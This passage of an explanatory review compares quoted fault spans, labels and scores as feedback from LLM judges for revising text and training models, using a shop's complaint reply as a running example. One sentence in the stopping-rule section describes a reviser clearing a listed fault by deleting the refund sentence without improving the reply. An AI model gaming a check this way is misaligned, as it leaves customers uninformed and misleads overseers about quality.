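Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide the nearest evidence in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*. They took lists of words that fit a definition, added two wrong words or removed two right ones, and told models to name any words to remove or add. Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters caught 71% and 86% of the wrong words but recovered only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. A 72-billion-parameter version recovered 37.5% but also suggested more than five needless additions to each correct list.

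In a similar test, GPT-5.1 was given every candidate word and a clear rule for choosing between them. It recovered 63.6% of the missing words but also proposed additions to 54.4% of the lists that were already complete. The difference between these two rates could be due to chance. Naming a missing word is harder than noticing that a required deadline is absent, so these results may overstate the problem for the shop.

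Judges that don't have to quote also overlook omissions. Fox and colleagues' simple judges did so, and they returned only scores or verdicts. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), judges had to decide whether the answer to a worked problem followed from the solution. The largest judge flagged 29.3% of solutions with an invented fact but only 4.7% of those with a deleted step, though accepting a solution is reasonable if the reader can infer the missing step. Having to quote therefore can't fully explain why judges miss omissions, but it could still make the problem worse.

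The shop could test this with two versions of a reply that differ only in whether they give the return deadline. It could try three prompts, one requiring a quote for every fault, one allowing an empty quote, and one asking for a separate label for each requirement. If the judge overlooks the missing deadline more often with the first prompt, the quote requirement is probably the cause. When the judge does report the fault, the shop could check which words it quotes. Quoting "Please return the kettle" would be sensible, but quoting "We are sorry" could lead a reviser to spoil the apology.

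## Does quoting the fault lead to a better revision than giving a score?

Experimental results are mixed. Quoted faults led to better revisions than scores or labels in some experiments, but in others, scores with written reasons did better than lists of errors, and feedback sometimes made good texts worse.

Most of these experiments use some form of a revision loop:

1. The generator writes a text.
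2. The judge evaluates it and returns a score, a label or a list of faults.
3. The reviser receives the text and the feedback, and writes a new version.
4. The judge evaluates the new version.
5. The loop stops or goes back to step 3 with the new feedback.

Many experiments stop after one revision. For the kettle reply, each form of feedback gives the reviser something different to work with:

| Feedback | What the reviser can do |
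|---|---|
| "2 out of 5" | Rewrite the reply and hope to hit the faults |
| "Fail" | The same |
| "R1, R2 and R3 fail" | Look for the words that break R2 and R3, and add the deadline |
| Two quotes without reasons | Change the right words, but guess what is wrong with them |
| Quotes with rules and reasons, and an empty quote for R1 | Delete the blame, correct the refund time and add the deadline |

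With the last form, the revision could be:

> We are sorry your kettle arrived broken. We will refund you in full in 5 to 10 working days. Please return the kettle within 30 days.

A reviser that receives only a score has to find the faults itself. This is easier if the reviser also has the specification, because it can check the reply against R1 to R4 as a judge would. Quoting the faults should therefore help most when the judge is much better than the reviser at finding them.

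### Does it help to know where the fault is?

*Self-Refine*, a well-known version of the loop published by Madaan, Tandon and colleagues in 2023, has one model write a text, criticise it and rewrite it. They found that specific feedback led to better revisions than generic feedback. But a model that criticises its own work can only correct the faults it notices. In 2024, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues studied finding and correcting mistakes separately, and reported the result in the title of their paper, *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them given the error location*.

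*Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback* (Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) also separated the two tasks, using 539 machine-written summaries, some of which contradicted their source documents or added information that wasn't in them. A small model, MiniCheck, labelled each sentence as supported by the source or unsupported. For each sentence labelled unsupported, a second model quoted the words at fault, explained the error and suggested a correction. A reviser then rewrote the summary.

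They compared this with a general request to make the summary more accurate, and with the same request made only for summaries that MiniCheck had flagged. The table gives the share of summaries rated better after revision, for two sets of summaries:

| Reviser | No feedback | Label only | Quote, reason and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1% and 0% | 7% and 2% | 13% and 7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11% and 6% | 9% and 3% | 17% and 14% |
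| GPT-4 | 13% and 6% | 19% and 19% | 21% and 18% |

The detailed feedback helped the two small models considerably, but GPT-4 did about as well with the label as with the feedback. The small models may have benefited partly from the suggested corrections rather than the quotes. Wadhwa and colleagues had also trained the Llama models on feedback and revisions written by GPT-4.

Without MiniCheck, the second model had to find the errors as well as describe them, and the Llama models improved no more than 1% of the summaries. GPT-4 improved 25% and 21%, more than it did with any other method. The small models fit the pattern that Tyen and colleagues described, but GPT-4 could find these errors without help.

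A model that is told what is wrong may still fail to correct it. *Feedback Friction* (2025) reports that models solved more problems as the feedback improved from only a verdict of right or wrong to a stronger model's analysis of the mistake. Some problems still remained unsolved after ten rounds. When o4-mini classified the causes of these failures, it attributed 62.8% to 100% of them, depending on the task, to revisers that hadn't properly incorporated the feedback.

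*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, September 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to measuring what each extra piece of information adds. The researchers took good answers to difficult questions, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic, and had a model insert one error into each. The model might swap cause and effect, replace a name, reverse a condition or remove an essential detail. In one example, an instruction to delete inactive accounts from a database becomes an instruction to delete every account.

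The reviser then received one of four kinds of feedback, and a stronger model that knew the right correction checked whether the error was gone:

| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to correct it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Each step helped both revisers, but the smaller one gained far more. Even the bare verdict raised its success rate by ten points, and Qwen improved most when the feedback went from describing the problem to giving a correction. The middle two rows come from a smaller sample, so small differences between rows may not mean much. The feedback was also always right, unlike a real judge's. It was written in ordinary prose, which could mention the words at fault but didn't have to quote them.

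### Spans and scores in translation

Ki and Carpuat compared three kinds of feedback by asking LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to improve translations. They used 1,000 translations in each of three language pairs (Chinese to English, English to German and English to Russian), each with one error that a human annotator had marked. The generic prompt only requested an improvement. The score prompt added a score out of 100, and the span prompt instead gave the location, type and severity of the marked error.

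Without worked examples in the prompt, all three kinds of feedback led to small improvements. With ten examples the improvements were larger, but most kinds of feedback still led to similar results. Scores helped least, and spans had little advantage over the generic request.

The source of the spans also made little difference. Ki and Carpuat tried spans from the annotators and from two automatic tools. In samples of 200 translations, the automatic spans matched the human ones in only 24 to 42 cases, but the revisions were of similar quality. If the model had relied heavily on the spans, which words they covered should have mattered much more. The model probably treated every prompt as a request for a better translation.

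Training changed this. Ki and Carpuat fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on translations with human error annotations, and trained another version to respond to the generic request. These are the results on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality on which higher is better:

| Translation | Chinese to English | English to German | English to Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
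| Prompted with ten examples | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained with generic requests | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Trained with marked errors | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The model trained with marked errors beat the one trained with generic requests in all three language pairs. On COMET, however, it clearly beat prompting only for Chinese-to-English translation. Besides correcting the marked words, it often rewrote the rest of the sentence to sound more natural.

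Bilingual annotators mostly agreed that these revisions were better than the originals, though they disagreed in about 40 of the 150 ratings for Russian. Some objected that the new translation read better but lost a nuance of the source. The annotators didn't compare these revisions with the output of the model trained on generic requests, so the evidence that spans beat generic requests comes only from automatic measures.

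In *LLMRefine*, Xu, Deutsch and colleagues (2023) got a larger benefit from error spans without training the reviser. They trained a judge to list each error's location, type and severity. Google's PaLM 2 then revised texts given the full list, only a score computed from it, only the information that there were errors, or no feedback. Because the same judge supplied all three kinds of feedback, this tests the form of feedback more fairly than a comparison between different judges would.

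The full list of faults led to better texts than the score or the label. In translation, the complete method gained up to 1.7 points on MetricX, an automatic translation measure. On ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference text, it gained up to 8.1 points in answering questions at length and up to 2.2 in summarising. Some of these gains came from trying several revisions and choosing among them.

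Only 28% of the characters the judge marked in translations into German matched the human annotations, and 30% in translations into English. The lists still helped, perhaps because many of the other marks were close to a real error or on an error that the annotators had missed. PaLM 2 was also a stronger model than the LLaMA-2 versions that Ki and Carpuat used, which may be why it could use the spans without training.

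### When the score comes with reasons

The clearest result in favour of scores comes from *FINEST* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of answers to sensitive questions in Korean, such as whether people with terminal illnesses should have a right to euthanasia. Models often answer such questions evasively. The researchers sorted errors into three categories. Content errors are bias, disregard for other opinions, breaches of social norms and predictions stated as facts. Logic errors are missing steps, contradictions, digressions and repetition. Appropriateness errors are failures to respond clearly to the question and its context.

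GPT-4o revised 3,000 answers in four ways. It received either no guidance, the definitions of the errors, the definitions with a list of errors, or the definitions with scores. Each entry in the list had a sentence number, an error type and an explanation, but not necessarily a quote. The scores ran from 1 to 7 for each category and came with a written justification. The table shows how much the share of sentences with errors fell, relative to the original answers:

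| Guidance | Content | Logic | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.62% | 8.65% | 21.26% |
| Definitions only | 34.70% | 6.56% | 13.71% |
| Definitions and list of errors | 38.15% | 12.35% | 24.19% |
| Definitions and scores with reasons | 29.11% | 15.66% | 33.09% |

The list of errors worked best for content, while the scores worked best for logic and appropriateness. This may be because a biased remark is usually in one sentence, whereas an evasive answer may have no particular sentence to change. In one example, the list marked every sentence as unresponsive. The score came with the justification that the answer never described the current extent of negative attitudes to homosexuality in Korea, which gave the reviser something to add.

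In that example, one of the written justifications given with the scores quoted the faulty phrase word for word, while the error list identified it by sentence number. The condition with scores could therefore include better quotes than the condition with errors, so the experiment didn't directly compare numbers with quotes. To find out what the numbers contributed, the researchers would have had to test them without the written justifications.

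The definitions alone explain much of the improvement in content. They reduced errors by 34.70%, more than the scores did, without any evaluation of the particular answer. A developer should try giving the reviser the specification before paying for a judge.

GPT-4o also wrote the feedback, made the revisions and measured the results. If it mistook harmless sentences for biased ones, it could have removed them and then counted their removal as an improvement. As a check, professional annotators compared 150 original answers with the revisions based on scores, and preferred the revision 88% of the time. Oh and colleagues didn't run the same check on the revisions based on lists of errors, so the check doesn't show which kind of feedback led to better revisions.

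No published experiment seems to have compared a label alone, a score alone, a quote alone and a quote with a reason under the same conditions. Xu and colleagues come closest, but their spans always came with an error type and a severity. Don-Yehiya and colleagues added information step by step, but they tested neither scores nor quotes.

The shop could run the missing comparison on a few hundred of its own replies. An expert would list the faults in each reply, and a program would turn that list into the four kinds of feedback, so that all four rested on the same judgement. The same reviser would revise each reply once with each kind of feedback. The shop could then count how many of the listed faults were gone, how many new ones appeared and how many other words changed. To isolate the effect of quoting, it would also need a version of the feedback that gives the reason but no quote.

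### How much should the feedback explain?

More explanation doesn't always lead to a better revision. In *Feedback as an Interface*, Liu, Tomori and colleagues (2026) had seven open models translate parliamentary speeches in six language directions and comment on their own and each other's translations. Another model rewrote 29,400 of these comments in a brief version and a detailed one, which were supposed to keep the same score, main problem and recommendation. The model that wrote the translation then revised it using one of the two versions.

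For one English translation of a German sentence about heart disease, the brief comment gave a score (75 out of 100), named two meanings the translation got wrong, and recommended correcting them. The detailed comment also praised what was right, quoted the German and the faulty English, and explained how each faulty phrase changed the meaning.

Brief feedback led to an average of 83.30 on xCOMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, compared with 80.67 for detailed feedback. It was ahead for every model in every language direction. But the original translations averaged 83.46 over the full set, so the brief feedback seems to have avoided damage rather than improved anything. (The averages cover different samples, which makes the small gap between 83.30 and 83.46 hard to interpret.)

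The rewriting itself may have caused part of the harm. Even when the rewriting model changed the comments as little as possible, the revisions scored 1.87 points lower than with the untouched comments. Liu and colleagues therefore also asked the judges to write brief or detailed feedback directly. Revisions based on brief feedback still scored higher, but by only 1.15 points, and the judges could have reached different judgements when asked for brief feedback than when asked for detailed feedback.

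Length alone doesn't seem to explain the result, because longer comments within each version did no worse than shorter ones. The extra detail may have drawn the reviser's attention to parts of the translation that didn't need changing. Quotes could cause the same problem, since quoting a good phrase to praise it could lead the reviser to change it. The detailed comment about heart disease contained more quotes than the brief one, so the experiment doesn't support the idea that more quoting is better. It also had no condition with only a score or only the main problem.

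The kind of detail in the feedback also affects the revision. In *Effective LLM Code Refinement via Property-Oriented and Structurally Minimal Feedback* (2025), when a program failed a test, showing the reviser the input with the wrong and expected outputs helped only modestly. Describing the failure as a violation of a general property the program should satisfy worked much better. For "within 24 hours", the equivalent would be to include the rule about refunds, because a reviser given only the quote might change it to "within 48 hours".

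### Using a score to choose a text

A score can help someone decide which texts need more work, or which of several attempts to use, even if it doesn't guide the revision itself.

The WMT25 competition also had a subtask on correcting 6,000 translations in six language pairs. Entrants received both scores and marked error spans for each translation. Lavie and colleagues ranked the entries by the average change in COMET. These are four of them, along with the organisers' two baselines:

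| System | Use of the quality information | Change |
|---|---|---|
| SurreyPAI-S1 | The score selects the model that retranslates the text | +0.020 |
| Phrase-S1 | None | +0.003 |
| Baseline with quality information | Gemma 3 corrects the translation | 0.000 |
| Baseline without it | Gemma 3 translates again from scratch | 0.000 |
| Pacifico | One model explains the errors and another corrects them | −0.006 |
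| SurreyPAI-S2 | A model fills in blanks where the marked words were | −0.011 |

The winner used the score to choose among six translation models, and the entry in last place relied most directly on the spans. But this is weak evidence about quoting in general, because the two methods differ in many other ways. Replacing marked words with blanks removes information that a reviser needs. If the kettle reply read "We will refund you in full ____", a model could easily fill the gap with "today".

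The winner also rewrote far more. Lavie and colleagues divided each system's gain by the amount of editing. For English-to-Icelandic translation, Phrase-S1 gained almost as much as the winner (0.032 against 0.037) with less than half the editing. Large rewrites are harmless if the new text is good, but they are a nuisance if someone has already approved most of the old text.

Generating several texts and keeping the one with the highest score can also work well. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this on medical and scientific questions in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. Compared with a single answer, choosing the best of 4 raised the average score by 7.8 points, and choosing the best of 40 raised it by 17.2. A different model did the final scoring.

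In the revision experiment, the judge compared an answer with a list of grading criteria, picked one to three improvements from a fixed list of eight, and wrote advice based on them. One round of revision raised the average score in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. The choice of judge made a large difference, and advice from Qwen3-30B-A3B helped more than advice from GPT-OSS-20B every time.

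Some of these gains may have come from giving the judge criteria that the generator didn't have. The experiment also didn't compare quotes with scores as feedback. But it shows a cheap alternative that the shop could test, which is to generate four replies to each complaint and send the one with the highest score. This can work only if at least one reply is good. If all four promise a refund within 24 hours, choosing among them can't remove the mistake.

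### Over-editing and false alarms

Over-editing means changing parts of a text that were already good. It can cancel out the benefit of correcting real faults, as the translations in Liu and colleagues' experiment show. The table gives average xCOMET results before and after revision with the judges' original comments, for four of the seven models:

| Translator | Original | Own feedback | Average over all judges |
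|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 79.26 | 75.16 | 78.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.66 | 81.89 | 82.52 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.55 | 83.39 | 82.85 |
| Gemma3-27B | 85.60 | 83.47 | 83.41 |

Qwen2.5-7B was the only one of the seven models whose translations improved on average after revision. Revision also raised scores by 3.29 points for German to Chinese, where the original translations were weak, but lowered them by 5.01 points for English to Spanish. A good translation has few faults to correct, and revising it can spoil phrases that were already good.

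The comments, rather than the rewriting itself, may have caused the decline. When the translators made a second attempt without any feedback, the results rose by 0.39 points on a sample of 2,700.

Other experiments also found that revising good text can make it worse. Ki and Carpuat asked their untrained models to improve 200 translations in which annotators had found no errors, and the automatic scores fell slightly. The larger model and the span feedback caused the least unnecessary editing. In Oh and colleagues' study, annotators tended to prefer the original answer to the revision when the original had high scores and few errors.

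False alarms make over-editing worse because they direct the reviser to words that were fine. If the judge wrongly quotes "We are sorry" as a breach of R3, a reviser that follows the judge deletes the apology and breaks R4. The harm from a score that is too low is less predictable, because the reviser has to choose what to change.

A simple calculation shows how accurate the quotes need to be. Let p be the share of quotes that identify a real fault, g the average gain from correcting one, and h the average harm from changing words that were fine. If the reviser acts on every quote, the average effect of a quote is

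p × g − (1 − p) × h

Revising in response to quoted faults helps on average only if p is greater than h ÷ (g + h), where p is the share of quotes that are right, g is the good a correction does, and h is the harm a needless change does. If g and h are equal, more than half of the quotes must be right. If h is a quarter of g, more than 20% must be. A fairly unreliable judge can therefore still be useful when a needless change is only harmless rewording, but not when it could alter a contract or a dosage.

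Several steps can limit the damage from false alarms. Wadhwa and colleagues left a summary unchanged unless MiniCheck had flagged at least one sentence, and told the reviser to make as few changes as possible. The reviser could also reject a quote if the specification doesn't support the criticism, though it may then reject valid criticisms too.

Another option is to restrict changes to the quoted sentence. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) describes a method in which a model finds the sentence the feedback is about, replaces the faulty words and removes any later text that may depend on them. The generator then continues from the corrected text. Removing the later text matters most in a chain of reasoning, where one wrong number can make all the later steps wrong. In the kettle reply, no other sentence depends on the refund time, so the rest can stay.

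Restricting the edits also means that faults the judge missed will stay in the text. This can happen even without such a restriction. In a case study in *FeedEval* (2026), which evaluates feedback on student essays, the essay revised with the poorer feedback kept problems that only the better feedback had mentioned. One advantage of a vague request is that a reviser that rewrites the whole text may happen to correct faults the judge missed.

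### A better revision can lose the comparison

Asking a judge which of two texts is better, as many researchers do, can give the wrong answer about whether feedback helped. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also studied 1,000 real conversations in which users had complained about a model's answer. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 89% of cases when given the user's complaint, compared with 70% without it. Qwen3-8B fixed it in 53% of cases with the complaint and 26% without. Yet when Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the revisions in pairs, it tended to prefer those made without the complaint.

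Such a preference can be reasonable if both revisions fixed the problem. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore looked only at cases in which the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem and the other had not. These are the shares in which the judge preferred the one that fixed it:

| Reviser | Inserted errors | Real complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.6% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.9% | 54% |

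The judge could also declare a tie, so it didn't necessarily choose the worse text in all the other cases. But it often failed to reward a correction. The revisions made without feedback contained more changes of style, such as tone and formatting, and the judge seems to have given these too much weight.

The judge also did worse on problems that a similar model couldn't fix without help. A model that can't identify why "within 24 hours" is wrong will have trouble both correcting it and recognising the correction. This could lead researchers to underestimate how much feedback helps on the problems where the reviser needs it most.

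The results for real complaints are less certain than those for inserted errors. When a human annotator checked whether the revisions had fixed the problem, agreement with the automatic check was 0.81 for inserted errors and 0.24 for real complaints, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Even so, it seems safer to check a revision against the faults that prompted it than to ask which text is better overall. For the kettle reply, the judge would check whether the revision removed the blame and the false promise, included the deadline and kept the apology.

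### When should the loop stop?

Revising until the judge returns an empty list is unreliable. A judge that raises many false alarms may never return one, and a judge that misses faults may return one too early. A reviser can also remove a fault from the list without improving the text. If it deletes the sentence about the refund, the reply no longer breaks R2, but the customer doesn't learn about the refund.

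Xu and colleagues allowed up to ten rounds of revision and compared three rules for accepting revisions. One accepts every revision, even if it is worse. Another accepts a revision only if its score is higher. This keeps the score from falling, but the reviser can get stuck. If a reply needs two changes to improve and the first makes it temporarily worse, this rule rejects the first change.

Their preferred rule, simulated annealing, always accepts an improvement and sometimes accepts a worse text. The probability of accepting a revision is

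min(1, e^((new score − old score) ÷ (n × T)))

Here n is a constant set to 4, and T is a "temperature" that starts at 0.8 and falls by 10% each round. The falling temperature allows risky changes early on and makes the loop mostly keep its current version later. If a revision adds a major error and lowers the score by 5, the rule accepts it with a probability of about 21% in the first round and about 2% by the tenth.

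All three rules depend on the judge, including the two that compare versions only by score. The quoted faults guide the changes, and the score computed from those faults determines whether the result is accepted. If the judge wrongly objects to the apology every time, the loop will favour replies without one.

The shop could use a simpler procedure. It would leave a reply alone if the judge found no faults, and otherwise allow one or two revisions. A revision would replace the previous version only if it fixed a listed fault without breaking another requirement. If the judge still listed the refund promise as a fault after the second revision, an employee would read the reply, since either the reviser can't correct the promise or the judge is wrong about it.

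## Can quoted faults improve the model or prompt behind the text?

Revising the kettle reply helps one customer, but the shop will have to correct the same fault again if the generator keeps producing replies that promise refunds within 24 hours. The shop could instead change the generator by training the model further or rewriting its prompt for answering complaints.

Several methods that train on marked faults have outperformed training on scores, but few of the experiments show that marking the words caused the improvement. Written feedback also helps improve prompts, sometimes even when the feedback is wrong.

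### Which words earned the penalty?

In reinforcement learning, a model writes a text and receives a reward, and training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make high-reward texts more likely. A language model writes one token at a time, so the training method has to estimate how much each token contributed to the reward. This problem is called credit assignment, and the main argument for using quoted spans in training is that they help with it.

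In its simplest form, the change to the weights is proportional to

Σ Aₜ × ∇ log p(yₜ)

Here yₜ is the token at position t, and p(yₜ) is the probability the model gave it. The term ∇ log p(yₜ) is the direction to move the weights to make that token more likely. The advantage, Aₜ, is how much better or worse the result was than expected. When the only reward is a score for the whole text, simple methods give every token the same advantage. A low score for the kettle reply then makes all 29 words less likely, including "We are sorry". If a judge quotes the blame and the false promise, training can penalise just those 12 words.

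A model can still learn from scores alone which words lower them, because it trains on many texts. Apologies appear in both good and bad replies, so their rewards and penalties mostly cancel out, while false promises keep lowering the score. Quoted faults should make this learning faster and less noisy, but they don't help with an omission, such as the missing deadline, because there are no words to penalise.

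Wu, Hu and colleagues gave an early demonstration in 2023 with Fine-Grained RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They replaced the single reward for a whole answer with separate rewards for different kinds of fault, such as irrelevance and factual errors, and applied these to parts of the answer, such as single sentences.

A more recent experiment, *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026), compares two training methods that compute identical advantages from several rewards and differ only in where they apply them. One spreads every advantage evenly over the text, and the other assigns each advantage to the tokens that matter for it. In the kettle reply, spreading the advantages evenly would give "within 24 hours" some credit for the apology and some of the penalty for blaming the customer. As the number of requirements grows, more of each word's reward comes from requirements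 unrelated to it.

The results fit this explanation. Assigning rewards to the relevant tokens raised accuracy by 2.4 and 3.2 points in two comparisons on IFBench, a test of following instructions, where each prompt had 5 to 13 rewards. The gains were 1.3 and 1.6 points on a task that turns questions into database queries, where each prompt had three. This is good evidence that training works better when rewards are assigned to the relevant tokens, but a method can do this without a judge that quotes faults.

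The location may not need to be very precise, either. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) finds that dividing a reward among sentences is more robust than dividing it directly among tokens, because token-level division can make early training unstable. The best version divided the reward among sentences, then made limited adjustments within each one. For the kettle reply, a "fail" on the third sentence might be nearly as useful as the quote "within 24 hours".

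### Training on the revisions

Marked faults can also improve a model indirectly, by producing better texts for it to learn from. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, used people rather than a judge to mark the spans:

1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered questions about reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and research papers.
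2. People highlighted phrases they liked or disliked and ticked reasons from a list, such as wordiness or a factual error.
3. The same model rewrote the disliked phrases one at a time, from left to right.
4. Each version and the next one formed a preference pair, in which the later version was the better one.
5. Training on these pairs made the better version more likely relative to the other.

For the kettle reply, the first pair would contain the original and a version without the blame. The second would contain that version and one with the right refund time. Because the two texts in a pair are nearly identical, the difference between them shows the model what to change, so no one has to assign a reward to each word.

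The annotators marked 1,303 disliked phrases in 277 answers, an average of 4.7 per answer. CH-Wang and colleagues compared several ways of making pairs and rated the resulting models with Elo scores, which they computed from head-to-head comparisons of the models' answers:

| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Elo, human judges | Elo, model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 1383 | 1355 |
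| Two answers that a person ranked | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original answer and first edit | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original answer and full revision | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Each version and the next, sampled | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| Each version and the next, all | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

Human judges gave the last method a 169-point lead over ranked answers, which corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons on the usual Elo scale. The extra work was small, as annotators took 455 seconds to mark and rank two answers, compared with 419 seconds only to rank them.

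The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the highlighted spans, because the edited pairs also involved reasons and a revision by the model, while the ranked pairs involved neither. To test the spans, another group of annotators would have to give the same reasons without highlighting any words. Training on single edits also had no statistically significant advantage over training on the full revision. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from a better answer to learn from, however the model arrived at it.

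The annotators almost never marked exactly the same words for the same reasons. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that this reflects different preferences, since nobody had to mark every fault. That explanation is plausible for questions of taste, but it would be worrying if the shop's experts disagreed as much about R2.

Training on nearly identical pairs can also make a model's output collapse. This sometimes happened with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train on preference pairs, when the two texts in a pair differed by a single edit. A variant designed for pairs of similar texts gave better results.

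### Turning quotes into rewards

*Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts the penalty directly on the quoted words. GPT-4o reasons about a text, then writes a critique and quotes good and poor phrases, at most two of each for summaries. A smaller Llama model learns to produce the same kind of critique and quotes, then acts as the judge while the model that writes the text is trained. Each token in a good phrase gets a reward of +1, each token in a poor phrase gets −1, and all others get 0.

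If each word in the kettle reply is one token, this simple rule deducts 9 points for the blame and 3 for the false promise, although the false promise is the more serious fault. The shop could correct this by dividing each penalty by the length of the quote and multiplying it by the fault's severity.

The penalty doesn't stay entirely within the quote, because earlier words may have led to the fault. Leaving aside a correction for the reward the model already expected, the advantage of the token at position t is

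Aₜ = δₜ + 0.95 × δₜ₊₁ + 0.95² × δₜ₊₂ + …

where δ is the reward of +1, 0 or −1, and 0.95 is a typical setting. The word "We" at the start of the reply comes 22 words before "within", so it gets 0.95²² = 32% of that word's penalty. "Please return the kettle" gets none of it.

If the penalty arrived only at the end of the text, 20 tokens after the fault, its effect on earlier tokens would be about 2.8 times weaker. Wang and colleagues conclude that their method is almost three times more effective at assigning credit to early tokens, but a larger penalty is better only if it falls on the right words.

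This approach handles omissions poorly. In one example, the critique is that a summary leaves out a writer's fear of rejection, but the quoted poor phrases are "first time author" and "finding a good editor". GPT-4o's instructions allow this because they count a phrase as poor if it takes up space better used for something more important. Training then discourages two accurate phrases, and the model never receives the explanation of what was missing, because the critique affects the update only through the quoted phrases.

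The main baseline was PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning method, with one score per text. The table also includes a method that used written feedback to revise texts and trained the model to imitate the revisions:

| Training signal | Summaries (ROUGE-L) | Programs that pass all tests | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score per text | 0.262 | 62.5% | 32.4 |
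| Revised texts to imitate | 0.259 | 62.3% | 30.1 |
| Quotes chosen without reasoning first | 0.275 | 59.2% | 28.6 |
| Quotes chosen after reasoning | 0.291 | 66.1% | 34.7 |

The full method did best on all three tasks. Without the reasoning step, quotes still worked better than scores for summaries. They worked less well than scores for programs and for AlpacaEval, a test of general questions, so poorly chosen quotes can be less useful than scores.

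This comparison isolates the effect of the reasoning, but not that of the quoted spans. To isolate the spans' effect, Wang and colleagues would have had to add up the same +1s and −1s and give the model only the total at the end of the text. Their main experiments compare quotes with scores from a separate source, so part of the gain may come from a better judge.

More detailed rewards didn't help. When the researchers raised the share of labelled tokens in summaries from about 30% to about 70%, ROUGE-L fell to 0.196, far below the result with a single score as the reward. Many of the extra labels were on verbs and function words, which added noise. Giving more weight to the nouns and verbs in a quote, or to its first words, also made the summaries worse.

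The smaller judge's quotes were often wrong when checked against GPT-4o's. On general questions, GPT-4o had also penalised 46% of the tokens that the judge penalised, and the judge found 22% of the tokens that GPT-4o penalised. For programs, where faults are easier to define, the figures were 84% and 71%. Wang and colleagues consider false alarms more dangerous than missed faults, because the model learns to avoid good words from a false alarm and learns nothing from a missed fault. Using the quotes made each training step take 9% to 11% longer.

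### Quotes for revision, labels for training

*EvoIdeator* (2026) describes a system that uses quotes and binary labels for different purposes. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model writes a research proposal from a research question and a short literature review. A judge checks the proposal against nine requirements, one at a time, and gives each a 1 or a 0. For every 0, it also quotes the words at fault, describes the problem and suggests a minimal edit. The model then revises the proposal using this feedback, and the judge labels the new version.

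The labels determine the reward. Five of the nine requirements are primary: grounding in earlier work, feasibility, a clear problem, awareness of risks, and a method that can test the idea. If a proposal meets at least four of these five, its reward is the number of primary requirements it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the number of requirements it meets out of all nine.

The formula is meant to keep minor requirements from distracting the model, but it can lower the reward for a better proposal. A proposal that meets three primary requirements and all four secondary ones gets 7. If it also meets a fourth primary requirement, the reward falls to 4.

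The system generates eight sequences of drafts and revisions for each question and compares the total reward of each with the average. Every token in a sequence gets the same advantage. The model uses the quotes to decide what to revise, but the system doesn't use them to assign credit.

A different judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, assessed proposals for 96 new questions. These are the shares that met each primary requirement:

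| Requirement | First draft, untrained | First draft, trained | Revision, untrained | Revision, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 85% | 99% | 94% | 99% |
| Feasibility | 9% | 19% | 25% | 31% |
| Problem | 5% | 6% | 91% | 94% |
| Risks | 1% | 3% | 19% | 35% |
| Method | 8% | 18% | 39% | 58% |

Feedback on the draft usually made more difference than training. With feedback alone, the share of proposals that stated a clear problem rose from 5% to 91%, probably because the judge's edits specified what to write.

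The researchers also trained a version without written feedback. Its first drafts were nearly as good as those of the version trained with feedback, so the model seems to have learned to write better first drafts from the labels alone. The quotes helped with revision, where the version without feedback stopped improving. The first-draft result is evidence that a team that wants good first drafts doesn't need quotes in training.

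This comparison removed the quote, the description and the edit together, so it can't show what the quote alone contributed. The researchers also didn't give feedback to the model trained without it, so they couldn't tell whether training with quotes makes a model better at using them.

Written feedback can replace scores even when it quotes nothing. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model to produce an answer when given GPT-5 nano's comments on that answer, followed by the question. The model thus learned which kinds of answers receive which kinds of comments. To get a good answer, the user puts praise before the question.

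The original model averaged 27.0% on five mathematics benchmarks. Further training on its own answers, using a judge's comments, raised the average to 38.7%, while ordinary training on the same judge's scores raised it to 38.4%. Comments were therefore about as useful as scores here, though they are supposed to contain much more information.

### Rewriting the prompt

Changing a prompt is cheaper than training a model, and it works with models whose weights the shop can't access. If the judge keeps quoting false refund promises, the shop can add the correct refund time to the writing model's prompt. In automatic prompt optimisation, a model revises the prompt based on its failures.

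*Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) revises a prompt in a loop. A model uses all the feedback from earlier rounds to propose a new version of the best prompt so far. An evaluator compares the two versions and explains the result. The loop keeps the better version and adds the explanation to the feedback, whether or not the new version won.

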